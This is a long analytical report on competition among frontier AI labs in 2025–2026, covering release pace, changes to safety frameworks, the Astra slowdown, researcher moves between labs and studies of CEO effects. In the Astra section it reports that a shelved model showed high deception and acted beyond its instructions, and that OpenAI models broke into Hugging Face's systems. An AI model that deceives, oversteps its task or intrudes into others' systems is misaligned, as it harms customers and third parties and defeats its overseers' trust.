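By the autumn of 2026, companies were releasing models so often that almost any launch closely followed a rival's, which made it hard to tell whether the rival had influenced it. *OpenAI cancels GPT-6.1 Astra because it lied, cheated, and accessed apps* (Gangwar, 2026) reports that OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra in early September and GPT-6 Sol and Luna later that month, with GPT-6.1 Astra planned for October. Google released four models in seven weeks that autumn.

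Technology also explains some of the speed of releases. OpenAI wrote in its *Preparedness Framework* (2025) that it could release better models more often because advances in reasoning gave models new abilities with less training. A company with no rivals would have had the same opportunity, but it might have saved the improvements for one large release a year, since customers would have had nowhere else to go.

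The two companies also raced to go public. Many advisers expected OpenAI to file first, but Anthropic announced a confidential filing on 1 June 2026 and OpenAI followed a week later. According to Reuters, both companies believed that the first to list could influence how investors valued the other. Planning to go public gives a company another reason to impress investors with a new model, and makes a public safety failure more expensive.

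### Less time to test?

Faster releases leave less time for safety testing, though the testing is not necessarily worse. In its account of the April 2025 framework, The Decoder noted recent reports that OpenAI had greatly shortened its safety reviews since GPT-4's release in 2023. The racing models would predict shorter reviews, but OpenAI had also automated more of the work, which could explain some of the time saved.

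Under the framework, every covered model goes through automated tests for dangerous abilities. A model also goes through slower "deep dives", such as laboratory studies or attempts by outside experts to misuse it, when the Safety Advisory Group, a group of OpenAI leaders, asks for them. Automation can save weeks without losing anything important if the automated tests are good substitutes for the slower ones. OpenAI planned to use occasional deep dives to check whether they are.

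In October 2024 Anthropic also extended the maximum interval between full assessments from three months of accumulated improvements to six, while keeping a separate trigger for large increases in computing power. It explained that the three-month schedule had forced teams to test often when they could have been improving the tests. Anthropic (2026) also records in its policy change log that its latest assessment had finished three days late. Either a wish for better tests or pressure from a crowded release schedule could have led to this change.

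Some tests take so long that more powerful models are available by the time testing ends. Anthropic (2026), in a post about its revised Responsible Scaling Policy, described supporting one such test, a laboratory trial to find out whether its models help people do dangerous biological work. Any developer advancing quickly would face this problem, but one without rivals could more easily wait for the results.

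Documentation has also fallen behind releases, as it did with Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro. At an international summit in 2024, Google and other companies promised to report publicly on their models' capabilities and risks. When Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro in March 2025, it announced that the model beat competitors by "meaningful margins" but did not publish a model card, the document that explains how a company built and tested a model. Outsiders could use the model for three weeks before Google published a simplified six-page card, according to Fortune (2025), and British lawmakers accused the company of a breach of trust. Google had called the release a "preview", and the delay does not prove that it skipped any tests.

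### OpenAI's competitor clause

Publishing a safety framework is easy, but complying with it can be very hard. Much of the difficulty depends on what rivals do, because a developer that stops to build safeguards falls behind only if others continue.

When OpenAI revised its Preparedness Framework in April 2025, it made the connection explicit. OpenAI wrote that if another frontier developer released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards, "we may adjust our requirements". High risk here means, for example, that a model could help someone with basic technical training make a known biological weapon. OpenAI could lower its safeguards only after rigorously confirming that a rival had done this, and only if it:

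- judged that the change would not meaningfully increase the overall risk;
- publicly acknowledged the change; and
- kept its own safeguards more protective than the rival's, and shared information to support this.

OpenAI's reason was that a rival's unsafe release would limit what OpenAI's own safeguards could achieve. If anyone can already get dangerous instructions from one company's model, another company's filters still inconvenience its customers but stop fewer attacks. The argument is weaker if the first model is hard to obtain or its developer later fixes it, because a second unsafe model would then help attackers who couldn't use the first.

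Fortune (2025) reported that critics of the clause included Max Tegmark, president of the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that works on extreme risks. The conditions do prevent one kind of race to the bottom. Two developers with the same clause could not keep undercutting each other, because each would have to stay more protective than the other. But both could still have grounds to relax their safeguards if a third developer's were very weak, as long as they stayed somewhat above its level.

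OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group also considers the existing risk from other companies' models whenever it judges whether a model's safeguards are sufficient. OpenAI did not attach the three conditions to this ordinary judgement, so a careless rival could make a given set of safeguards look sufficient without OpenAI announcing any change to its requirements.

OpenAI was preparing for something that "might" happen, and did not identify a rival's release that had made the clause necessary. Competition influenced the promise through what OpenAI expected rivals to do. The clause alone does not show that OpenAI later used weaker safeguards.

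### Anthropic drops its pledge to pause

Anthropic's change went further. The first version of its Responsible Scaling Policy, from September 2023, required the company to "temporarily pause training of more powerful models", as quoted by PC Gamer, if it could not keep up with the necessary safety procedures. The pledge did not depend on whether other companies did the same.

Version 3.0 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy*, which took effect on 24 February 2026, separated what the company planned to do regardless of what others did from what it thought the whole industry should do. Anthropic wrote of the industry-wide recommendations that "we cannot commit to following them unilaterally."

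The difference between the industry-wide standard and Anthropic's own plan matters most for very capable models. For AI that could greatly accelerate research, the standard requires a strong argument that even the most powerful governments could not use the model, or a stolen copy of it, to make a catastrophe significantly more likely. Anthropic could carry out its own plan without meeting that standard. The plan is to work on ambitious security projects, keep and analyse records of all critical development work, and test its models' behaviour and publish the results.

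Anthropic mainly argued that a pause by one company could make the world less safe. If others continued, "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace", and the company that paused would no longer be able to do useful safety research. Anthropic acknowledged that this had not yet happened. Like OpenAI with its clause, it was responding to what it expected rivals to do.

Anthropic gave other reasons as well. It wrote that its tests often could not show whether a model had crossed a danger threshold, that American politics had turned against regulation, and that one company might be unable to build some of the safeguards needed for later models. The research organisation RAND, for instance, had described its highest security standard for AI models as "currently not possible" and likely to need help from national security agencies.

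Those problems would have existed without competitors, and Anthropic would probably have had to rewrite parts of its policy anyway. But under the old policy, if Anthropic could not build a safeguard, it was supposed to stop until it could. The technical problems made a long pause more likely. Such a pause would have delayed Anthropic's revenue even without rivals, but with rivals the company could also have lost its place at the frontier. Competition is therefore probably the main reason Anthropic gave up the pledge.

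Public statements at the time support this reading. Anthropic told Business Insider that the decision reflected "heightened competition" and a lack of effective regulation, according to Firstpost. An executive told TIME that unilateral commitments did not make sense "if competitors are blazing ahead", as Semafor reported. Anthropic was attributing its decision to outside factors, so these explanations deserve some caution, but they agree with the policy's text.

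Anthropic retained some promises that depend on what competitors do. Those that can require a delay apply only to "highly capable" models, which it defined roughly as those that could compress two years of AI progress, at the 2018 to 2024 pace, into one year.

| Situation | What Anthropic promises | Will it delay? |
|---|---|---|
| It has or will soon have such a model, and clearly no competitor soon will | A strong argument that it has contained catastrophic risk | Yes, if necessary, while it believes it has a significant lead |
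| Every competitor with such a model, or about to have one, can make a strong safety argument | Overall risk reduction at least as good as theirs | Yes, if necessary, until it matches them |
| A competitor has a much better safeguard that Anthropic could match at similar or lower cost | A significant effort to match it | Not necessarily |

The promise that applies when a developer has a clear lead resembles the stronger team's behaviour in Armstrong and colleagues' model, and the promise to match safe competitors resembles the mutual restraint in Fudenberg and Koh's model.

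None of the three promises requires a delay in a close race against even one careless competitor. Such a race may be the most likely situation, given how often the lead changes, and it is the most dangerous one in the formal models. Anthropic clarified in April 2026 that it remained free to pause whenever it thought it should. This lets its leaders act on their judgement but gives outsiders no commitment to hold them to. Version 3.4 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy*, from July 2026, still contained an appendix of commitments related to competitors.

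Mowshowitz writes in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that many outsiders who follow the subject closely thought Anthropic had broken its word, and that some concluded no laboratory's safety commitments were worth anything. The new version of the policy does require a public report on risks every three to six months and, in some circumstances, an outside review. These requirements make it harder to hide a gap between Anthropic's safeguards and its recommendations, but they do not oblige the company to close the gap before training a stronger model.

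### The race to the top

Competition can also spread good practice. Anthropic calls this a "race to the top", in which companies have a reason to strengthen their safeguards when a rival does. Anthropic considers its original policy a success in this respect because OpenAI and Google DeepMind adopted broadly similar frameworks within a few months.

The dates are consistent with Anthropic's policy having prompted OpenAI's framework. Anthropic published its policy on 19 September 2023, and AGORA's *OpenAI Preparedness Framework (Beta)*, an entry in a database of AI governance documents, dates OpenAI's first framework to 18 December, 90 days later. The order alone does not show causation, since both companies were responding to the same public concern about more powerful models.

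OpenAI's later revision contains better evidence that companies competing for customers were reading and borrowing from one another's safety policies. In a footnote, OpenAI acknowledges that its use of separate reports on capabilities and safeguards "parallels" Anthropic's updated policy, which had introduced such reports six months earlier. Another footnote credits Meta's framework with helping to shape the criteria OpenAI uses to decide which dangers to track.

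Laws later gave companies another reason to have a framework. In May 2026, OpenAI (2026) published a separate governance framework explaining how its practices fit new requirements in California and the European Union. Both Anthropic and *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, from the AI governance research centre GovAI, point out that the voluntary frameworks had helped to shape those laws. Anthropic's early example may have had a lasting effect even on companies that never wanted to imitate it, because a legal duty still applies when a company changes its strategy.

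Developers can copy each other's safety measures most easily when those measures cost little. In *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?*, Trout (2025) argues that developers invest too little in safety research because they pay large upfront costs while many of the benefits go to others. Those shared benefits also help good ideas spread, because once one developer has paid for the research, a rival can adopt a published report format or a known type of filter without repeating all of it.

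In May 2025, Anthropic introduced stronger protections against chemical and biological misuse, including filters that block dangerous content. Some other companies have since installed similar filters. Anthropic described the cost to its business as reasonable. But before reaching the levels at which it expected safeguards to become much more expensive, it gave up its pledge to pause. The race to the top has spread documents and affordable protections, but there is little sign that it has made it easier to promise a long, costly pause.

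### Slowing Astra and shelving its successor

OpenAI slowed the release of its coming model, Astra, in August 2026 after early tests suggested that it might be able to find and exploit unknown security flaws in many well-protected systems without human help. OpenAI could not rule out that Astra had reached "critical" cyber capability, the highest level in its framework. It expanded its safety testing and paused internal work that did not meet stricter security requirements, according to Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026). Axios' *OpenAI's Astra model delay spotlights AI scaling risks* (2026) describes this as possibly the first public case of a frontier developer slowing a model specifically because of cyber risks.

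In its statement of 18 August, *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities*, OpenAI gave two causes, Astra's apparent ability and an incident in which OpenAI's models had broken into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. According to Fortune (2026), the incident involved GPT-5.6 Sol and an unreleased model that OpenAI later deactivated, but not Astra. OpenAI also paused its largest run of reinforcement learning, a form of training by trial and error, and had not said when it would resume, according to eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach 'Critical' Cyber Threshold*.

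No rival had slowed down before OpenAI did. Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026) reported that Anthropic had insisted only days earlier that its safety measures were good enough for it to continue. Both companies were preparing to sell shares to the public. In February, the heads of Anthropic and Google DeepMind had suggested that no company could slow down alone without help from regulators. OpenAI's decision and Anthropic's training delay in November are evidence against the strongest version of that claim.

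The slowdown was short, however. OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra on 3 September, 27 days after Axios first reported the concern. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) confirmed that the model had reached the critical level and described stronger protections against harmful hacking. The framework helps to explain why OpenAI acted, because its April 2025 text required the company to stop developing a critical model until it had specified adequate safeguards. The break-in had also shown that the danger was real, and another one before a flotation could have been very expensive.

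On 28 September OpenAI confirmed that it would not release GPT-6.1 Astra, planned for October, because the model "didn't quite meet the bar" for safety. *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn't Quite Meet the Bar'* (Ray, 2026) reports that, according to Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, the model had shown high levels of deception and had gone beyond its instructions without checking back. Gangwar reported that the model was expected to be much better at handling tasks without human help, so OpenAI gave up a product that customers would have wanted.

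But these faults also make a product worse. A business that lets an AI model handle its files and accounts needs to know that the model will report honestly and stay within its task. If GPT-6.1 had misled customers or used their apps without permission, they could have moved to Claude or Gemini. Trout argues that market forces do more to prevent accidents that harm a product's own buyers than catastrophes that harm everyone else. Competition may therefore have rewarded OpenAI for withholding this model, even though it had also encouraged the rapid schedule for releasing it.

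OpenAI's sacrifice was also moderate, because it was already selling GPT-6 Astra and released a later version, GPT-6.2 Astra, in November. The August slowdown is better evidence of caution that customers would not have demanded, because the likely victims of an AI system that hacks other companies are mostly not its customers.

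## Which way do researchers move between developers, and why?

Google DeepMind can delay a paper for six months, but the researchers who wrote it can leave for a rival sooner and take much of what they know with them. Talent flow, the movement of researchers and engineers between employers, therefore affects how long a developer stays ahead. It also gives some indirect evidence about leaders, because people who could work almost anywhere are choosing whom to work for.

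### Arrivals and departures

In August 2026 Zeki Data used public information to track 20,900 people in research and advanced engineering at ten companies. It counted research scientists, research engineers, machine-learning engineers and similar staff, but not managers, executives, interns or people in customer-facing or non-technical jobs. The count may therefore leave out some of the best-known departures, several of which were by vice presidents. Nolan, who reported the results, warned that a count based on public information may miss people.

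In the second quarter of 2023, about 12 people joined DeepMind for each one who left. By the third quarter of 2026, that ratio had fallen to about 2. In 2025 the ratio was 3 at Meta, 5.7 at OpenAI and 22 at Anthropic. In the year before the study, 25% of the people who left DeepMind went to Anthropic, 21% to Meta and 14% to OpenAI. DeepMind's share of hiring in Europe, the Middle East and Africa also fell, from 49% in 2022–23 to 18.6% in 2025–26, and Anthropic and the French developer Mistral gained the most from that fall.

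These ratios depend on how fast a company hires as well as how many of its staff leave. Suppose two companies each have 100 researchers and lose 10 of them in a year. If one hires 160 people and the other hires 30, their ratios are 16 and 3, even though researchers at both were equally likely to leave.

Zeki's growth figures allow a rough correction for fast hiring. Anthropic's technical staff has grown by an average of about 152% a year and OpenAI's by about 97%. The share of staff who left is the growth rate divided by one less than the ratio of hires to departures. If growth in 2025 was close to those averages, Anthropic lost about 7% of its technical staff that year (152/21) and OpenAI about 21% (97/4.7). Fast hiring therefore explains part of the difference between their ratios, but OpenAI's researchers still seem to have left at about three times the rate of Anthropic's.

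In an earlier study with similar results, SignalFire (2025), a venture capital firm that tracks careers through public LinkedIn profiles, found that 80% of Anthropic's recruits were still there after two years, compared with 67% of OpenAI's. Those rates imply yearly losses of about 11% and 18%. SignalFire studied employees in general over an earlier period, so its figures should not match those above exactly.

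| Developer | Arrivals per departure (Zeki) | Average yearly growth in technical staff (Zeki) | Recruits still there after two years (SignalFire) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 22 (2025) | 152% | 80% |
| OpenAI | 5.7 (2025) | 97% | 67% |
| Meta | 3 (2025) | Not reported | 64% (whole company) |
| Google DeepMind | About 2 (third quarter of 2026) | 27% | 78% |

DeepMind's fall from 12 to 2 is also hard to interpret. DeepMind merged with Google Brain at the start of the quarter in which its ratio was 12. If Zeki counted Brain's researchers as arrivals when they updated their profiles, that figure is too high. The latest figure can cover only part of a quarter, because Zeki compiled its data in August. Slower hiring would also have lowered the ratio, even if researchers were no keener to leave.

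Nolan reports that DeepMind had a net loss of expertise in large language models and in systems that also handle images or sound. Specialists in these areas made up 19.2% of the people who left in the past year and 15.6% of those who joined. But if two people joined for each one who left, DeepMind would have gained about 31 specialists and lost about 19 for every 100 departures, a net gain of 12. The particular people DeepMind lost may matter more than the number who left.

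### Why an 8-to-1 flow can mislead

SignalFire's best-known finding is that engineers were eight times more likely to leave OpenAI for Anthropic than to go the other way. The ratio for moves from DeepMind to Anthropic was nearly 11 to 1. SignalFire acknowledged that some of this imbalance was to be expected because DeepMind has a larger and longer-serving staff.

Suppose a large company has 4,000 engineers and a small one has 500. In one year, 80 engineers move from the large company to the small one, and 10 move the other way. The flow is 8 to 1 in the small company's favour, but engineers at the two companies were equally likely to switch, because 80 is 2% of 4,000 and 10 is 2% of 500. If the large company had only 1,000 engineers, the same 80 would be 8% of them, and they would be four times as likely to switch as the small company's engineers.

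The small company also needs jobs for its 80 recruits, who equal 16% of its original staff. A company with a fixed headcount could not take them, however much researchers wanted to work there. A lopsided flow towards Anthropic is therefore partly a result of its rapid growth, which depends on customers and investors as well as on what researchers think of the company.

The retention figures support this caution. DeepMind kept 78% of its recruits for two years, almost the same share as Anthropic, even though far more people moved from DeepMind to Anthropic than the other way. In early 2025, DeepMind was losing people to Anthropic but wasn't losing an unusual share of its staff overall.

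SignalFire (2026) published another edition in June 2026, but it has no figures for moves between laboratories or how long their staff stay. Zeki's study is therefore the better guide to what has happened since the earlier edition.

### Meta's expensive recruits

In the summer of 2025, Zuckerberg tried to build a leading lab quickly by hiring from the labs ahead of Meta. Meta's offers could exceed $100 million for the first year, according to Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2025), and WIRED reported packages of up to $300 million over four years. DeepLearning.AI's *Big AI Lures Talent With Huge Pay* reports that Meta also compensated recruits for shares they would forfeit by leaving their employers. Zuckerberg visited some recruits at home, sometimes bringing homemade soup.

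Meta's offers attracted researchers, at least at first. Gurman and Wagner (2025) reported that Meta signed four OpenAI researchers on one Friday in June. It also hired Ruoming Pang, who had led Apple's work on AI models, and Nat Friedman, the former head of the software site GitHub.

Several people soon left Meta. Ethan Knight quit its core research team within weeks, according to The Decoder's *Meta's superintelligence hires left for OpenAI after only a few weeks* (2025). Shengjia Zhao, one of the four from OpenAI, reportedly threatened to go back. Business Insider counted at least eight departures from the superintelligence group, according to Gizmodo, but some of the people who went to OpenAI were longtime Meta employees rather than recruits from the hiring drive.

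Pang stayed at Meta for about seven months. Business Today (2026) put his package there at more than $200 million over several years, much of which he presumably gave up by leaving early. OpenAI had pursued him for months.

The Wall Street Journal reported that Andrew Tulloch, a co-founder of Thinking Machines, turned down a Meta package that included bonuses worth $1.5 billion. He joined Meta a few months later and stayed less than a year. Albergotti (2026), in *AI researcher Andrew Tulloch is leaving Meta*, reported that Tulloch had delayed his departure until Meta launched Muse, its new family of models, in September 2026. It was unclear why he was leaving.

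These stories may make the hiring drive look worse than it was, because recruits who stay rarely make the news. Judging it fairly would require a full list of recruits and where each worked a year later. Meta still hired three researchers or engineers for every one it lost in 2025, and it was the second most common destination for people leaving DeepMind. The drive gave Meta a functioning laboratory and new models, but by the end of 2026 Meta had not caught up with OpenAI, Anthropic or Google.

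### There and back from Thinking Machines

Mira Murati left OpenAI to found Thinking Machines. She had hired about 20 people from OpenAI before she announced the company in February 2025, according to *OpenAI and DeepMind are losing engineers to Anthropic* (Nolan, 2025). That July, Thinking Machines raised about $2 billion at a valuation of roughly $12 billion.

In January 2026, OpenAI rehired two co-founders of Mira Murati's start-up Thinking Machines, Barret Zoph and Luke Metz, along with Sam Schoenholz, a member of the start-up's founding team. At least two more researchers left Thinking Machines that week, one for OpenAI. Kahn and Goldman (2026), in *Wave of defections from former OpenAI CTO Mira Murati's $12 billion startup*, describe conflicting accounts of Zoph's exit. Murati reportedly told staff that Thinking Machines had dismissed him for "unethical conduct". Fidji Simo, then OpenAI's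 head of applications, wrote that Zoph had already told Murati he was thinking of leaving, and that OpenAI did not share Thinking Machines' concerns.

A former OpenAI researcher in touch with people at Thinking Machines told Kahn and Goldman that the departures had "more to do with money than otherwise". The researcher also mentioned frustration with the start-up's product plans, though that frustration had eased by then, and suggested that Simo might have wanted to disrupt Murati's fundraising. Losing founders frightens investors, so a rival may gain from hiring them even if it doesn't urgently need their work.

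The returns did not last long either. By June, Zoph had left OpenAI again, without a public explanation. Metz joined Meta in August, his third frontier laboratory in eight months according to The Next Web's *Meta hired Luke Metz seven months after OpenAI hired him back*. Lilian Weng, another co-founder of Thinking Machines, left in late July, saying that the role was affecting her health and that she wanted a more focused job. Days later The Information reported that she was rejoining OpenAI to work on using AI to improve AI.

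### Two departures from Google in June, four in August

Noam Shazeer's career shows how hard developers will try to recruit one researcher. He joined Google in 2000 and co-wrote the 2017 transformer paper with seven others. According to 钛媒体's *三天内连失两位传奇* (2026), he left in 2021 because Google would not release a chatbot he had built with Daniel De Freitas. The two then founded Character.AI. Google later paid about $2.7 billion in a deal that brought Shazeer back, and made him co-leader of Gemini. On 18 June 2026, less than two years after his return, he announced that he was joining OpenAI. Altman replied that he had wanted to work with Shazeer since OpenAI's first day, about ten years earlier.

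The next day John Jumper, who shared the 2024 Nobel Prize in Chemistry with Hassabis for AlphaFold, announced a move to Anthropic. In his post, as quoted by Singh (2026) in *US scientist John Jumper to leave Google DeepMind for Anthropic*, he mentioned his nearly nine years at DeepMind but gave no reason for leaving. Hassabis replied by praising what they had achieved together. Two more AlphaFold researchers, Jonas Adler and Alexander Pritzel, soon followed him. By August, 13 of the AlphaFold2 paper's 29 authors had left DeepMind.

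In August Jeff Dean, Google's long-time chief scientist, left after 27 years to start a company called Discovery Loop. Three other senior figures, Sanjay Ghemawat, Oriol Vinyals and Quoc Le, went with him. Google announced Hassabis's change of role the same afternoon, but the timing does not show that one event caused the other. The founders would have needed longer than that to plan a company, and had probably decided to leave before they saw how Kavukcuoglu would run the laboratory.

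### Pay and shares

Five current and former DeepMind employees gave Nolan these reasons for the recent departures: cash-heavy offers from Meta and Microsoft, shares in companies about to go public, frustration over Google's place in the AI race, and low morale. They were explaining the departures of a group, and often of other people. Neither Zeki nor SignalFire asked the researchers they counted why they moved.

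Money could explain many of the moves. Shazeer and Jumper left Alphabet, a listed company, for two companies that had filed to go public earlier the same month. A new employee's shares in such a company can rise much faster than Alphabet's, and a listing makes them easier to sell. Money could also explain why researchers returned to OpenAI from Thinking Machines, which could offer only shares that might never be worth anything. In Axios' *AI's talent wars have a loyalty problem* (2026), some researchers also said they feared losing their bargaining power once AI did more of their work, which is a good reason to take a large offer now.

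Pay does not explain why Pang and Tulloch left Meta after such short stays, because leaving early cost them a lot of money unless their next employers made up the difference. Shazeer had presumably become wealthy from Google's deal with Character.AI, so more money may have mattered less to him than to a younger researcher.

Meta made the largest offers while it was behind other developers, as one would expect if researchers prefer to work at leading laboratories and need extra pay to work elsewhere. Axios' *AI lab musical chairs hits Google the hardest* (2026) lists a company's prospects of leading the field among the things researchers consider, along with pay, computing power and trust in its leaders.

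When a developer falls behind, frustrated researchers leave, their departure encourages others to follow, and the developer falls further behind. A chief executive thinking of slowing down for safety may therefore worry about losing staff as well as customers. At Anthropic, caution could partly offset this effect if it attracts people who would not work for a less careful company.

### Computing power and the freedom to publish

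Google makes its own AI chips, but its researchers still have to compete for them. In May 2026, The Star's *Google's own AI researchers jockey for access to its computing* reported that the researchers sometimes felt they were losing out to paying customers. Google's search and cloud businesses also wanted the chips. Access to them affected which projects researchers chose, how fast they worked and which leaders they allied themselves with. Google said it had a rigorous process for directing chips to the most important work.

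Google sells chips to some of its rivals, including Anthropic. According to The Decoder, it also agreed to supply Mirendil, a new AI laboratory, with more than $100 million worth of computing. A researcher who leaves Google may therefore still use Google's chips, and share them with fewer colleagues.

Access to computing power helps to explain moves to OpenAI and Anthropic, which have bought enormous amounts of it. It also fits the departures from Thinking Machines, because a start-up may struggle to buy enough chips. It is a weaker explanation for leaving Google to found a company, unless the founders can raise a great deal of money. For example, David Silver, who led the work on AlphaGo, left DeepMind earlier in 2026 and raised $1.1 billion for his start-up, Ineffable Intelligence. A laboratory without customers can also devote nearly all its chips to research.

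Zeki's founder, Tom Hurd, linked DeepMind's losses to its tighter rules on publishing, which came in at about the same time. The rules may well have made some academics more willing to leave. But 39% of leavers went to Anthropic or OpenAI, which also keep many of the methods behind their best models secret. A researcher who wanted above all to publish would have had better choices, including a university. The wish to publish freely therefore probably does more to explain why some researchers left than where they went. The same goes for the wish to do open-ended science instead of improving Gemini, although some researchers who wanted this founded companies where they could choose their own work.

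### Colleagues, mission and leaders

Many of these people moved in groups. Four left OpenAI for Meta together, three returned to OpenAI together, two followed Jumper, and four founded Discovery Loop. If an admired scientist moves for a particular reason, three friends may follow because of the scientist. Counting all four moves under the scientist's reason would then make it look four times as common as it was.

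Researchers most like to cite mission as their reason for moving, since it reflects better on them than pay, and sometimes the evidence supports them. Jan Leike, who had worked on safety at OpenAI, moved to Anthropic in 2024 and criticised OpenAI for putting "shiny products" ahead of safety. Anthropic's founders had also left OpenAI, reportedly over similar concerns. According to OODA Loop, when Meta began making its offers, Amodei refused to match them, saying this would be unfair to equally good colleagues whom Meta had not approached. Amodei said that staff were staying anyway.

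SignalFire's figures give that statement some support. Anthropic already had the best retention of the labs studied in early 2025, well before it went public. Employees also credited the company's openness to debate and the freedom it gave researchers. But its shares were rising in value, so employees could have stayed either because they believed in the mission or because they wanted to get rich.

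By 2026 the two motives were even harder to tell apart. A source told Axios that Amodei was worried about people joining for the money rather than the mission. Anthropic's flotation in November should eventually make the motives easier to distinguish, because if many employees leave once they can sell their shares, they were staying for the money.

Leaders seem to be better at attracting people than at keeping them. Altman pursued Shazeer for a decade, and Zuckerberg's visits to researchers' homes helped bring in some who might have ignored a recruiter. Someone else running Meta could have made the same offers but might not have made those visits, so some of the hires were probably due to Zuckerberg's personal influence. Murati drew about 20 people out of OpenAI before her company had a public name, but at least four of her co-founders left within about a year. Jumper left DeepMind even though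 he had shared a Nobel Prize with Hassabis.

Distrust is harder to trace as a reason for leaving. Leike publicly blamed OpenAI's priorities, and Axios reports that researchers consider whether a company's leaders will use their power responsibly. But most people who leave have good reason to stay polite about a former employer. They may need references, still own its shares, or want to go back, as Metz, Zoph and Weng did.

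Pay and the prospect of working at a leading laboratory explain the moves better than loyalty to any one leader does. Researchers moved in both directions between OpenAI and Meta within months, while both companies kept the same chief executives. Anthropic is the most likely exception, because it was already losing few researchers when rivals could offer more cash.

### Waiting periods

An employer can try to slow these moves with a non-compete clause, which bars someone from joining a rival for a set time after leaving. According to Nolan, Google DeepMind uses clauses of six to twelve months for some researchers and pays their normal salaries while they wait. California, where OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta have their headquarters, voids almost all such clauses. English courts can enforce reasonable ones, so DeepMind has an option in London that these rivals lack in California.

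A clause that makes departing researchers wait a year before joining a rival can be very valuable to their employer when the lead in models changes within months. By the time a researcher starts the new job, what they know about the old employer's latest model may be out of date. Their judgement lasts longer, since someone who has learnt how to run a huge experiment, or which promising ideas tend to fail, will still know it a year later. These clauses can also put off good candidates, who may prefer an employer that will let them leave freely.

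Even where non-competes don't apply, trade-secret law lets people change jobs but not take confidential information with them. More than 400 former Apple employees work at OpenAI. Apple is suing OpenAI, alleging that OpenAI used Apple's internal codenames to get confidential information from job candidates.

### Buying the team instead of the company

A large company can also hire a whole team without taking over the business that employs it. It typically hires the founders and key researchers, leaves the rest of the company to carry on without them, and pays for a licence or a stake so that investors get something back. This is often faster than a full takeover and may attract less attention from competition authorities.

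Google's deal with Character.AI followed this pattern, as did Meta's deal with Scale AI, a company that prepares training data. Meta bought a 49% stake in Scale, according to *What's really happening with the hires at Meta Superintelligence Labs*, and Scale's chief executive, Alexandr Wang, joined Meta to run its AI work. In June 2026 the chipmaker Nvidia hired the team behind Essential AI, including Ashish Vaswani, another author of the transformer paper.

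These deals are risky because people, unlike patents or data centres, can leave. Google paid its $2.7 billion largely to get Shazeer and some of his colleagues, but he stayed for less than two years.

A company that hires a start-up's researchers may also let them go soon afterwards. In late June 2026 Meta hired specialists from Virtue AI, a safety start-up, including its co-founders Bo Li, Dawn Song and Sanmi Koyejo. It let them go about three months later. A Meta spokesperson said that "the arrangement didn't work out as planned" (Gold, 2026, *Meta parts ways with Virtue AI*). The company blamed a clash of working styles and said that its superintelligence laboratory was still working on safety (전, 2026, *메타, AI 안전 전문가들 영입 3개월 만에 해고*). Virtue AI had previously worked with Anthropic and OpenAI, so Meta's hiring may also have deprived its rivals of an outside supplier of safety work for those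 months.

### Shorter leads, higher costs

Researchers who change jobs spread know-how that never appears in papers, such as which methods worked at full scale and how to rescue a failing training run. Parekh argues in *AI*, a commentary on the talent war, that laboratories become more alike when the same few hundred people rotate through all of them. This would help explain why leads are so short, though shared suppliers and published research have a similar effect.

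Shorter leads could make the race more dangerous, since the stronger team in Armstrong and colleagues' model takes fewer precautions when it knows a rival is close. People who change jobs also bring their new employers a rough idea of what rivals can do. This could help developers hold each other to restraint, but the knowledge is incomplete and soon out of date.

This movement is also expensive. OpenAI offered retention bonuses of up to $1.5 million and let new employees receive their shares sooner. Google DeepMind offered some leading researchers $20 million a year, according to Reuters' *OpenAI, Google, xAI battle for superstar AI talent, shelling out millions*. SignalFire found in 2026 that 9.2% of staff at six frontier laboratories worked in human resources and recruiting, a larger share than at big technology companies. Departures also interrupt projects and unsettle the people who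 remain.

Even the largest pay packages are small compared with the cost of computing. A package of $300 million over four years costs $75 million a year. Meta expected to spend between $66 billion and $72 billion in 2025, mostly on data centres and other equipment, so one such package would add about 0.1% to its spending. If the researcher made Meta's chips even 1% more productive, the gain would be worth several times the pay. High salaries alone are therefore unlikely to slow the race much.

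The movement may also be concentrating safety researchers in fewer companies. Leike's move and Anthropic's origins suggest that people worried about safety have gathered at Anthropic, but the published results from Zeki and SignalFire don't include separate figures for them. Working together could help them make faster progress and give them more say over one developer's decisions. Their concentration would also leave fewer people at other companies who are able to spot a dangerous model and willing to object to its release.

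## How much do leaders matter in organisations generally?

Frontier developers have rarely changed leaders, so most of the evidence on how much leaders matter comes from ordinary companies and countries. Some researchers compare results under many different leaders and estimate how much of the variation is associated with who is in charge. Others study leaders who died or fell ill, since accidents and illness usually have little to do with how well an organisation was doing.

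### Dividing up the variation

The CEO effect is the share of variation in company results that researchers attribute statistically to who the chief executive is. To estimate it, they collect many years of results, usually return on assets (profit divided by the value of everything the company owns). They remove the effects of anything that affected all companies in a given year, such as a recession, then the average differences between industries, and then those between companies in the same industry. Any remaining shift in a company's results that starts when the chief executive changes and lasts while the new one is in office counts towards the CEO effect.

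Stanley Lieberson and James O'Connor began this line of research in 1972 with a study of 13 industries over 20 years. Many scholars took their results to mean that circumstances leave leaders little influence, but Thomas (1988) argued that the same results showed leaders making a real difference. Most later estimates attribute about 15% of the variation in company performance to the chief executive. In one typical American sample, the chief executive accounted for 13% of the variation in return on assets, about as much as the industry (12%). The company accounted for 19% and the year for 4%, while the other 52% remained unexplained.

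The effect may have grown. *Has the "CEO Effect" Increased in Recent Decades?* (Quigley and Hambrick, 2015) covers 1,015 American companies between 1950 and 2009. Averaged over several measures and methods, the CEO effect rose from 10–12% in the earlier decades to about 20% in the later ones. Quigley and Hambrick suggest this happened because shareholders began to demand bolder action, technology changed faster, and companies had more strategies to choose from. All of this applies to AI companies. Lieberson and O'Connor had also found larger effects in fast-growing industries than in slow-growing ones.

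Bertrand and Schoar (2003), in *Managing with Style*, followed just over 500 top managers who spent at least three years at each of two or more large American companies between 1969 and 1999. The sample covered about 600 companies. If a manager buys many businesses while running one company and does the same at the next, the habit is probably the manager's own.

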